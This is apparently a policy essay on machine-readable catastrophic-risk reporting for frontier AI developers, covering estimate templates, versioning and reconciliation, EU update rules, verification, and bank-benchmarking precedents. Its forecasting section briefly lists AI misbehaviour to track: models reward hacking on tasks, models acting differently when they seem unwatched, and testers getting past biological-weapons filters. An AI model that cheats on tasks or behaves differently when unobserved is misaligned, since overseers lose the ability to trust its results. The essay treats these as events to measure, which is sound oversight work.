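More seriously, neither cyber model gives the probability of a catastrophe. Both give expected losses, which are averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean fraud that costs $1 billion every year, or a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. The state laws address the second kind of risk. Expected loss could be a useful optional field, but it can't replace the probability of passing a threshold.

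Murray and colleagues intend their method to support claims such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". However, their ranges describe only uncertainty about the average loss and leave out year-to-year variation in losses. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. Regulators should therefore be wary when a developer uses this kind of range to calculate the probability that damage will exceed a threshold.

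Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence for biology was too limited to support a numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection. Most existing tests cover the early planning stage and parts of the stage where an attacker modifies the pathogen. There are no agreed AI tests for preparing the pathogen as a weapon or spreading it, where the obstacles are mostly practical skill and equipment. A developer could still ask experts to guess, as Alder did, but their answers for the untested stages would rest on judgement.

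The time experts need is another obstacle. Murray and colleagues' full procedure takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, which would be hard to repeat for every release. Developers may not need to repeat it, because the experts estimate the risk at several levels of benchmark performance. A developer can test its next model and look up the estimate for that score, until the benchmark becomes too easy or changes in the world make the estimates out of date.

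### Do the numbers give false precision?

An entry of 0.02 in a database looks like a measurement even when it is a guess, and people who copy it into a chart may leave out the range. The published models support this criticism. Anterola and colleagues' starting figure of $500 billion has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and all their dollar results rise and fall with it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. If a regulator set a legal limit of 0.5% and approved a model estimated at 0.4%, it would be relying on a difference much smaller than the disagreement between groups of assessors.

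Verbal thresholds have the same uncertainty, but it is harder to see. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training produce chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

Numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a developer predicts that AI will increase cyber losses "significantly", almost any outcome fits. Murray and colleagues argue that if it predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, somebody has to re-examine the estimate. They also sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them along with the reasoning. The expert objected to all three. This was one reviewer in a field with a lot of data, so the result is weak evidence about biological risk, where reviewers have much less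 to check estimates against.

The template can make false precision less likely by rejecting any central value without a range. The EU's Model Documentation Form sets a minimum number of significant figures, and a risk template could set a maximum of one. Developers who can't justify even one significant figure could choose a band, such as 0.1% to 1%, from a fixed list. With these rules, concern about false precision is a good reason not to base automatic decisions on the estimates, but not a good reason to avoid collecting them.

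Developers may also worry that a number will be used against them in court. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest estimate that includes its range, method and evidence should be easier to defend on those grounds than a bare assurance that the risk is low.

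### Hazards and trade secrets

A detailed risk estimate can help an attacker. Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps partly to find the bottlenecks, so that defenders know where to concentrate. A similar list for biological weapons would be as informative to a terrorist as to a defender. Competitors could also learn about an unreleased model from its snapshot identifier.

The information in most of the thirteen fields, such as a twelve-month horizon or a threshold of more than 50 deaths, would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a product. The threshold, unit, horizon, method and choice of total or added risk could therefore always be public. The record needs only the overall probability, so the step-by-step calculation can stay with the regulator, behind the evidence links. For an unreleased model, the public could see a code that only the regulator can match to a name.

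*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a similar division for reports on internal models. Developers would give regulators a confidential annex on threats from their own staff, since details of access controls and monitoring could help a malicious employee. The part on models that misbehave would be more suitable for a public summary. The access-level field applies the same division to each field, so a company can withhold a sensitive entry without withholding the whole page.

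It is harder to decide whether to publish the probability itself. If public records ranked models by the risk that remains with safeguards in place, somebody planning an attack could choose the riskiest one. Developers already publish test scores that give some idea of this, but a ranking would be easier to use. A regulator could publish broad bands and keep the exact figures confidential, so the public could still see whether a company's risk was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

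When a developer withholds a field, the public record should give a reason from a fixed list, such as "trade secret" or "public safety". Officials and journalists could then count how often each company uses each reason. The regulator can still compare estimates fully if it receives the complete record, which is normal in the EU but not guaranteed in California.

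## Tracking versions of the model, the estimate and the template

Aspen's record contains one estimate, for one model, at one date. Aspen will eventually release a new model, reassess the old one or have to fill in a revised template, and each of these can change the probability it reports. If its figure falls from 0.40% a year to 0.30%, an official who wants to find out why needs three version numbers with every filing: the exact model snapshot Aspen assessed, the version of the estimate (first, second and so on), and the edition of the template whose definitions Aspen followed.

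### Four filings from one company

Each record also needs its own identifier, which the company never reuses, so that later records can link to it. Suppose the first edition of the template accepts any horizon and the second requires twelve months. Aspen's filings might look like this:

| Record | Model snapshot | Issue | Template edition | Probability | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | aspen-2-2026-08-03 | 1 | 1 | 20% over five years | none |
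| A2 | aspen-2-2026-08-03 | 2 | 1 | 2% over five years | corrects A1 |
| A3 | aspen-2-2026-08-03 | 3 | 2 | 0.40% over twelve months | replaces A2 |
| A4 | aspen-3-2027-02-10 | 1 | 2 | 0.30% over twelve months | earlier model: aspen-2-2026-08-03 |

In A1, a clerk typed 0.2 instead of 0.02. The figure was wrong when Aspen filed it, so A2 "corrects" A1. A2 had no errors, but the new edition requires a different horizon, so A3 "replaces" A2. An official who made a decision using A1 should review that decision, while a decision based on A2 can probably stand. The eCTD format for drug applications has one "replace" operation for both situations, which makes it hard to count how often a company has corrected an error.

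A4 links to the older snapshot but doesn't correct or replace any record, because Aspen 2 may still be on sale. A3 and A4 are therefore both current. The regulator keeps all four records, including the wrong one, because somebody may already have quoted it.

AI developers already revise their safety documents, but readers can't always tell the versions apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has at least two versions, both with the same title and "February 2026" on the cover. In the later one, Anthropic added a changelog of its revisions, such as lowering a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anyone who cites "the Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026" could mean either version.

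### When the EU requires an update

Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a company updates its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions under which the company expected its justification to fail has occurred.
- The model can do more, behaves differently or has new ways to act, for instance because of further training, extra tools or more computing power per answer.
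- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the company's tests, or better test methods have appeared.

A change in the estimate triggers an early update only if it undermines the justification. If Aspen's estimate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% and Aspen still considered the risk acceptable, it could argue that its justification was intact. The AI Office might then not see the new figure until the next routine update.

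Routine updates are due at least every six months, but only for models that are among the company's most capable on the market. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

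These exceptions avoid some unnecessary paperwork, but they leave gaps in the series. An unchanged model can become more dangerous when the world around it changes, for example if laboratory equipment gets cheaper. A model also drops off the six-month schedule once the company's newer products overtake it, although customers may keep using it for years.

| Reason for the update | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office must have it |
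|---|---|---|
| the company deliberately changes a model and offers the change to customers | before the change goes on the market | within five business days of the company confirming the update |
| the company learns of any other grounds | within "a reasonable amount of time" | within five business days of the company confirming the update |
| six months have passed | in time for delivery | at least every six months |

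Measure 7.7 also allows a delay of up to 15 business days for companies acting in good faith, but it's unclear whether those 15 days include the usual five. If Aspen confirmed an update on Monday 1 February 2027, the report would normally be due on 8 February. With the full extension, it would be due on 22 February if the 15 days include the usual five, or 1 March if they don't.

Each updated report must include a version number, the date and a changelog describing "how and why" the company changed it. Measure 1.3 requires the same for the company's safety framework. Because the framework defines the company's risk tiers, its version number is the closest EU equivalent to a template version number, although each company has its own framework.

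Suppose Aspen writes: "Version 3, 1 February 2027. We revised our estimate of biological risk to reflect an improved method and new test results." This describes how and why, so it seems to satisfy the Code. An official still wouldn't know:

- what the old and new figures are
- whether the old figure was wrong or had become out of date
- which snapshot each figure covers
- how much of the change came from the method and how much from the tests
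- whether Aspen's other estimates, which used the old method, are still valid

Public changelogs can be more precise than this. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) corrected the stated token budget for one test from one million to unlimited, and gave the section number and both wordings. No score changed, but anyone who had compared the result with another model's score at one million tokens would have to withdraw the comparison. Software could find every such comparison if the limit were recorded in a machine-readable field, but with a prose changelog people have to remember which comparisons they made.

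### A lower figure for a riskier model

Aspen reported an annual risk of 0.40% for Aspen 2 and 0.30% for Aspen 3, but it used a different method for each. Its staff estimated Aspen 2's risk as a single overall probability and Aspen 3's by working through each step of an attack. To compare the two models fairly, Aspen also applied the new method to Aspen 2 and got 0.20%, so the estimated risk rose from Aspen 2 to Aspen 3.

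| | Estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Aspen 2, old method | 0.40% | |
| Aspen 2, new method | 0.20% | −0.20 points, from the method |
| Aspen 3, new method | 0.30% | +0.10 points, from the model |

This table is a reconciliation. The two changes add up to the fall in the reported figure:

0.30 − 0.40 = (0.20 − 0.40) + (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.20 + 0.10 = −0.10

The estimated risk rose by half under the only method that Aspen used on both models. Without the middle row, Aspen could truthfully announce that its estimate had fallen by a quarter. A template should therefore require a reconciliation whenever the method changes, with extra rows if the company also changed its safeguards, its customers' access or the definition of the harm. Aspen would file the recalculated 0.20% as a restatement, in a fifth record that replaces A3, with "new method" as the reason.

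The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Aspen had instead applied the old method to Aspen 3 and got 0.60%. The model change would then have added 0.20 percentage points and the method change would have subtracted 0.30. Either order gives a total change of −0.10 and shows the rise from the new model, but a regulator comparing companies needs them all to use the same order. Re-estimating the old model with the new method is more useful, because it gives the regulator figures for both models under the current method.

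The direction of a change between two estimates can be more reliable than either estimate on its own. If the same nine people assess both models by the same method, many of their mistakes will affect both figures. For example, someone who underestimates how hard it is to obtain a pathogen will overestimate the risk from each model. A rise of 0.10 points may therefore be meaningful even though it is small compared with Aspen's original range for Aspen 2, which was 0.5% to 6% over five years, or roughly 0.1% to 1.2% a year.

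The main burden of re-estimating the old model is the experts' time, since they have to assess a model the company may be about to withdraw. The company also has to keep the old snapshot usable in case the new method needs new tests. If it can't re-estimate the old model, it should explain why, and any chart of its figures should have a gap at that point so that readers don't mistake the fall from 0.40% to 0.30% for a trend.

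#### Test scores need restating too

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If a model's horizon was ten hours before the correction and eight after it, a newer model that scores nine looks 10% worse than the old figure but is 12.5% better than the corrected one. The size of the cut varied between models, so multiplying every old figure by 0.8 would not correct them all. Each figure needs to be recalculated, and so does any risk estimate that relied on it.

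Anthropic's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and the company recalculates the whole index when it adds new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the new values therefore don't exactly match those in earlier reports. Both these shifts and the differences between the top models are well within the error bars. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, each with a 95% interval at least eight points wide. A reader who took each score from that model's own system card might rank the two in the wrong order. Anthropic avoids this by reporting both scores from the same calculation.

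### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The Opus 5 card, published on 24 July 2026, rated it "very low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rated it "low". A reader with only these two documents would probably conclude that the newer model was more dangerous.

The documents published in between suggest a different cause. Anthropic raised the rating in its August *Risk Report* (2026), more than five weeks before it released Opus 5.5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In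 the later Opus 5.5 card, the rating "remains" low.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A reconciliation would put the whole change in the rating in a row for new evidence. The row for the new model would be zero, or at least too small to register on a scale this coarse.

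The Opus 5 card rates the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes", while the Opus 5.5 summary rates the risk of "catastrophic harm". The definition may have changed slightly, or Anthropic may mean the same thing by both. The contents page of the August report lists new threshold definitions for automated AI research and for novel weapons, but none for misalignment. The rating also covers "our models" collectively, not Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 alone.

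The history also includes a correction from 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) changed the description of alignment risk in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Alignment risk in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| before 25 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, first issue | low, by mistake |
| 25 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, corrected | very low |
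| 24 July | Opus 5 card | very low |
| 14 August | Risk Report | low |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 card | low |

A program that collected each summary on the day it came out would wrongly record an improvement between June and July. A "corrects" link would let the program remove the mistaken entry.

The August report also shows why a filing should give both the date of its evidence and the date of submission. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July, about a month before publication. If the estimates are sorted by publication date, the rating rises from "very low" in July to "low" in August, but if they are sorted by coverage date, the "low" rating comes before the Opus 5 card and the risk appears to fall.

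The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that, in the report, Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous requests. In a template, Anthropic would correct every record from those months in which it had entered "as deployed" for its safeguards, because the safeguards were weaker than the assessors believed.

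### One product name, several models

Developers access Opus 5.5 as "claude-opus-5-5", but Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A cyber risk estimate for the product therefore depends on both models, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.8 twice. Conversely, two names can refer to the same weights, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards.

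A company could also change the snapshot behind a product name without telling anyone. The template could make these changes traceable by requiring a dated log of the snapshots each name refers to. A checksum would cover only the weights, so filters, standing instructions and routing rules would need a separate identifier.

Even a single report can draw on several snapshots. Anthropic ran most of the tests for the Opus 5 card on the final version, but used an earlier snapshot for the tests of AI research ability and judged it representative. For biological risk, it reported the highest score from several snapshots, including a version without safeguards. These choices are reasonable, and taking the highest score is cautious, but they mean that each piece of evidence needs a snapshot identifier, as does the estimate.

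#### The same weights with more time or tools

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Anthropic tested this by having models design RNA sequences under two setups. In the standard setup, each model had a million tokens and a two-hour limit on tool use. In the extended setup, it had two million tokens, a 24-hour limit and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by another model.

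In the standard version, Opus 5 was level with or slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on most measures, but in the extended version it was slightly behind on all but one. Since the extra resources changed which model was ahead, an official can't correct for them by adding the same number of points to every score.

The Code lists extra tools and more computing power among the grounds for an update, but the company decides whether a change is material. A template could make that decision easier to check by recording the tools and the maximum computing power per task that the estimate assumes. If Aspen's estimate covers tasks of up to ten million tokens and Aspen raises the limit to 100 million, the estimate no longer covers the product, and software could detect the mismatch.

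#### Models that never go on sale

Anthropic's August report also covers Model 2, a model that Anthropic has no plans to release but that its staff use "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The EU Code requires a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, so one may never be due for Model 2.

Leaving out such models can reverse the apparent trend. Thezvi reports that, on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. An official who saw only the first two scores would think that this ability had declined.

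Requiring a record for every internal model would be impractical. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions in its normal research. A workable rule might require a record once staff start using a model for ordinary work. The model would keep the same identifying code, and if the company later released it, the new filing would link the product name to that code.

Model 2 also shows why the estimate's history has to include its uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than it had been in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", so a database that stored only the rating would have recorded no change.

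### Would a fixed template go out of date?

AI changes so quickly that a regulator could spend two years agreeing on a template and find it obsolete by the time it is issued. The Opus 5 card supports this objection. Anthropic dropped the CyberGym cybersecurity benchmark because the best models now get maximum or near-maximum scores. Anthropic also used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous abilities, but Opus 5 beat the top human threshold on all but two of them, so the company now reports the results only for comparison. If a regulator had made either test a compulsory field in 2025, it would now learn little about the newest models from the results.

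The objection is convincing for lists of tests but much weaker for the rest of the template. A threshold in deaths, a twelve-month horizon or a median with a range doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. A regulator could therefore keep these fields in a stable core and put the recommended tests, scenario codes and types of safeguard, which go out of date quickly, in separate modules. Each module would have a date in its name, such as "bio-tests-2027-1", as XBRL taxonomies have a year in theirs. A filing would list the core edition and the modules it used, and the regulator would keep old modules online so that people could still interpret old filings.

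A new module still breaks the series unless it overlaps with the old one. Anthropic handled this well in the RNA test. It reported two new measures that better distinguished recent models, and kept the original two for consistency with earlier cards. A regulator could require results from both the old and new tests for one round of filings. This is extra work for developers, but without the overlap a company could blame any bad result on the new test.

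The core may eventually need revising. It assumes that risk belongs to one snapshot, an assumption that will become less useful if more products divide their work among several models, as Opus 5.5 already does for cybersecurity. In a statement on the page *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review and update it regularly, for example every two years. That would probably be often enough for the core. The modules would need updating much more often, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5, and at that pace about a dozen models could appear between reviews.

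## Checking what is filed

Version numbers and reconciliations let an official follow Aspen's estimate from one filing to the next, but every filing could still be wrong. A regulator can check filings at five levels, each harder than the last.

| Level | Example rule | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and well-formed | a record with a central value must also give a range | software |
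| Internally consistent | a risk with safeguards must not exceed the same risk without them, unless the developer explains why | software |
| Consistent with earlier filings | a new figure for the same snapshot must link to the record it corrects or replaces | software |
| Supported by the linked evidence | the tests and expert answers must justify the estimate | people who know the subject |
| True | the stated probability must match the real one | nobody, for a single rare event |

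The FDA's automatic rejections of drug submissions stop at the first level. The second level can catch more interesting mistakes. Suppose Aspen files a 0.3% risk for Aspen 3 with safeguards as deployed and a 0.2% risk with safeguards off. Software flags the pair because filters should make an attack harder. But both figures could be right if, for example, the "off" record covers a few hundred employees and the "as deployed" record covers the public. The software should therefore compare only records that match on every other condition.

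Software can also check that the probability never rises as the outcome threshold increases, that added risk doesn't exceed total risk, and that a five-year risk is no lower than the one-year risk starting on the same day. But a developer could invent numbers that pass all these checks, and could pass the third level by repeating last year's wrong figure.

At the fourth level, software can only do the arithmetic. If Aspen's evidence link leads to nine expert answers, a program can recalculate the median and catch a typing error. It can't determine whether the nine people knew enough about pathogens, or whether a virology test justifies an estimate of 0.3% rather than 3%, because those judgments depend on facts outside the filing. A language model could read the evidence and point out weak reasoning, but an expert would have to check its objections. The regulator might also be relying on a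 model made by the company under review.

### What a signature proves

Wasi and colleagues propose that developers sign their risk manifests digitally. The developer calculates a checksum from the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can then verify who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't guarantee that the manifest is truthful, which would require the developer to have run a fair test.

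For example, Aspen's model might answer 60 of the 100 questions on a biology test correctly. Aspen could then delete 40 of the questions the model got right, report a score of 20 out of the remaining 60, or 33%, and sign the result. The signature would be valid even though the score makes the model look much less capable than it is.

Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors to deal with this by rerunning the tests on the same data, whose checksum is in the manifest. This wouldn't require retraining the model, and it would catch an invented score. In Aspen's case, though, the auditor would run the remaining 60 questions, get 33% again and confirm the result. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask where the questions came from and whether there had been others.

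An auditor also cannot re-run an expert's judgement. A signed record proves that nine people gave certain answers by a certain date, which prevents Aspen from quietly improving them after an accident. Wasi and colleagues accept these limits and describe the manifest as a verifiable minimum, with stronger checks added on top. They argue that signatures make false claims "provable rather than merely disputable". This helps an investigator, although usually after the harm has occurred.

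### Why banks are a useful precedent

Bank supervisors have the same problem with estimates that nobody can fully verify. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its own capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international rules of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, large banks can use their own models to work out how risky their loans are. They estimate two main quantities:

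- the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year
- the loss given default, which is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened

Lower risk estimates allow a bank to hold less capital, so banks have a financial reason to be optimistic. Banks publish their estimates in fixed templates under "Pillar 3", the disclosure section of the Basel rules. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) suggested that standard definitions and templates could make these disclosures easier to compare. It also called for banks to explain the main causes of changes between reporting periods, much like Aspen's reconciliation.

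A template still can't show why two banks' figures differ. One may have safer customers, or it may be more optimistic about similar customers. The Committee separated the two explanations by giving 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers.

| Borrowers | Number on the list | Average share of the banks' exposure to such borrowers | Spread between banks |
|---|---|---|---|
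| governments | 46 | 44% | widest |
| banks | 77 | 32% | in between |
| companies | 1,287 | 10% | narrowest |

Each bank reported its estimate of the probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had a real exposure. Banks with their own loss models also reported the loss given default, usually for the same standard type of loan. Because they reported only on real exposures, the banks supplied figures they used in practice, not estimates prepared specially for the exercise.

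The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) has a capital ratio of 10%. If it used the typical bank's estimates for the same borrowers and its risk-weighted assets rose to $125 billion, the ratio would fall to 8%, with no change in its customers or capital.

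The Committee calculated how far each bank's ratio would move from 10% in this way. The ratio moved by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two points in either direction for the most extreme. The calculation assumes that banks treat their other exposures to governments, banks and companies as they treated those on the list. This is a large assumption for companies, because the list covered only about a tenth of the exposure to them. The Basel Committee (2013) found roughly as much variation in a similar exercise on trading risk with 15 banks.

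Supervisors then visited 12 of the banks. Some of the outliers had applied data on medium-sized firms to very large companies. Others had little data on losses and had used expert judgement to adjust their estimates. Supervisors could identify the outliers from the common list, but they had to talk to the banks to find out why the estimates differed.

The banks probably disagreed partly because they had little data, since the borrowers on the list rarely default. This is discouraging for AI, because AI catastrophes have even less of a record. However, the banks' agreement on rankings suggests that relative judgements may be more reliable than absolute ones.

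#### What annual benchmarking has achieved

The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a benchmarking exercise every year. Its latest credit report, EBA (2026), covers 99 banks and uses data from the end of 2024. For home mortgages, a tenth of the banks estimated an average default probability of 0.37% or less, and another tenth estimated 1.40% or more.

These figures describe each bank's own customers, so some of the spread reflects real differences in risk. To find out how much, the EBA compared the estimates with the banks' average default rates over ten years. Banks with higher default rates tended to report higher probabilities, but banks with similar records still reported widely different ones. The EBA concluded that the underlying risk did not explain all the variation.

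For loans to companies, the range that contains nearly all the banks' average estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The EBA thinks stricter rules and supervision may explain this. But estimates of loss given default show no clear trend. The EBA began its programme to repair banks' models in 2016 and expected most changes by January 2022, but some banks were not due to finish until 2026.

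The EBA also found that banks' estimates depend on their purpose. Banks estimate default probabilities for regulators and again, under different rules, for their financial statements. For home mortgages, the typical bank's accounting figure was 63% of its regulatory figure. Safety margins in the regulatory figures explain part of the gap. An official would learn very little from comparing one bank's accounting figure with another's regulatory figure, even if both fields were labelled "probability of default".

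In the trading exercise of 43 banks, EBA (2026) found little variation in the standard measure of possible trading losses. It found more variation in a version that assumes a period of market stress, and in a measure of losses from defaults and downgrades. Banks seem to agree more about ordinary losses than unusual ones, so AI developers will probably find it hard to agree about catastrophes.

### The same scenarios for every developer

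An AI regulator could copy the common list of borrowers by writing a few reference scenarios and asking every developer to estimate them. The scenarios would fix all the conditions, including the model. A suitable one might be a model that anybody can download, together with a standard set of test results. For example:

> Within twelve months, somebody uses the reference model, with no safeguards, to carry out a biological attack that kills at least 50 people.

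Every developer would be judging the same event, so any differences would come from its methods and assumptions. An official could use these differences to interpret the estimates that developers file for their own products. Suppose Aspen and Beech file these figures for attacks of the same size, over the same period:

| | Reference model | Own model | Own model compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
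| Aspen | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 times |
| Beech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.5 times |

Beech's model looks twice as dangerous as Aspen's on the raw figures. But Beech's assessors also gave the reference model four times the probability that Aspen's did, so they may just be more pessimistic. Relative to the reference model, Aspen's model looks riskier. This adjustment works only if a pessimistic team exaggerates every risk by about the same factor, which may not be true. An official should treat the reversal as a reason to question both companies, not as a corrected ranking.

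The exercise would need protections, because a company might give the reference scenario to its best experts and let two junior employees estimate the risk of its own product. The Basel Committee avoided a similar problem by accepting only estimates for borrowers to which a bank was actually exposed. An AI regulator could require the same assessors and method for both estimates, and check this in the method, assessor and evidence fields.

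The regulator should also collect every answer before revealing any of them, so that developers can't copy the middle of the range. The Basel Committee warned that banks might treat benchmarks as "safe harbour" estimates, and said that variation should not shrink because banks report less risk overall. It also considered some diversity in risk management good for financial stability, since banks that all use the same method can all make the same mistake. Similarly, five AI developers who all report a risk of 0.1% could all be wrong.

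Reference scenarios also have to change. The EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/2070* (2025) revised the financial instruments that banks must value for the 2026 exercise, along with the instructions and templates. An AI regulator would have to replace its reference model as technology improved. It could keep one old scenario in each round so that officials could tell whether developers had become more pessimistic or the new model was more dangerous.

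### What a decade without a catastrophe would prove

Banks can check many of their estimates against what happens. If a bank lends to 10,000 people and gives each a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, it expects about 100 defaults that year. If borrowers default independently, 200 defaults would be very strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

Catastrophes from AI don't offer enough cases for this kind of backtesting. Take ten developers, each with the same constant annual risk, and assume that one developer's catastrophe doesn't affect the chance of another's. Ten years give 100 developer-years, so the chance of no catastrophe in all that time is:

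- (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 90% if the annual risk is 0.1%
- (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 37% if the annual risk is 1%

A quiet decade is therefore fairly likely even if each developer is ten times as dangerous as it claims. It is still some evidence for the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would end the decade about 71% confident in 0.1%, but would still see about a 29% chance that the risk of mass deaths is ten times higher.

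Waiting longer doesn't help much. If each of ten developers had a 1% annual risk of a catastrophe, it would take about 30 years for the chance of having seen none to fall to 5%. If the risk were 0.1%, it would take about 300 years. Developers replace their models within months and change their safeguards even more often, so the early years would reveal little about the products on sale by the end.

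A single catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't settle the figure. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade is about 10% if the annual risk is 0.1% and 63% if it is 1%. A developer that had estimated 0.1% might be right to say it was unlucky.

### Forecasting smaller events

Developers could instead forecast events that happen often enough to score. Some of the indicators in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* would be suitable, such as incidents of "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. The guide recommends them as evidence for a risk report, but a template could ask for a forecast of each one:

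| Precursor event | Possible forecast | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| a model cheats on a task | cases per 10,000 internal tasks next quarter | the developer, with an auditor checking a sample |
| a model misbehaves in a test where it seems to be unwatched | share of trials | outside testers |
| testers get past the filters on biological weapons | probability within six months | outside testers |
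| staff break the security rules | number of cases next quarter | the developer, with an auditor checking a sample |
| a critical safety incident occurs | number within a year | the state |

Regulators will already receive some data on the last of these. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

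A simple way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Suppose Aspen gives testers a 20% chance of getting past its filters within six months, Beech gives them a 70% chance of getting past its own, and they succeed at both companies:

- Aspen's score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
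- Beech's score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, so Beech did better this time. One result could be luck, but an average over 50 forecasts would reveal a company that was regularly overconfident.

Scoring companies on their forecasts is better than ranking them by their number of incidents. A company with good monitoring will find more incidents, so a ranking by number would penalize it. If forecasts were scored instead, a company that expected many incidents and found many would do well. It could still stop looking once it had reached its forecast, so an outsider should count the incidents or at least check the logs.

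Scores on these forecasts would be useful mainly for detecting bad assessors. If a developer can't predict how its model will behave next month, an official has little reason to trust its estimate of the risk of biological attacks. A good score wouldn't validate an estimate of catastrophe, because somebody who can predict how often testers will get past a filter may have no idea how often terrorists will turn the model's output into a weapon.

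### Who would do the checking

Financial auditors already have some experience of checking machine-readable reports. For a company's XBRL filing, an auditor can check that:

- the company used the right taxonomy
- its own tags are accurate
- each figure has the right tag
- the source data are reliable
- the complete file reached the regulator on time

An ordinary audit opinion covers the accounts as a whole, but a program may extract a single figure and ignore the rest. A careful audit of a tagged file therefore has to check that each figure is right by itself. Likewise, an auditor's statement that a 200-page AI safety report is reasonable "overall" wouldn't help officials much if they were comparing only the probability field.

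The independent audits that start in Illinois in 2028 will check compliance, not whether an estimate is right. If Aspen's framework promises an assessment by at least five experts, an auditor can confirm that at least five took part. But Aspen can comply without giving a probability if its framework doesn't promise one.

California's governor has signed two bills on outside assessment, CIO Dive reports. One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. The state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The law takes effect in January 2027, but participation is voluntary, so developers that want to hide problems can opt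 out.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires an independent third party to carry out. SB 53 does not require such an audit. If the final law kept that definition, California would have a list of approved auditors but would not require frontier developers to have one check their catastrophic risk reports.

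Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. They could observe tests as they happened, so they would be more likely than an annual auditor to notice that Aspen had deleted 40 questions. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026 and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it or tell a regulator without the company's permission.

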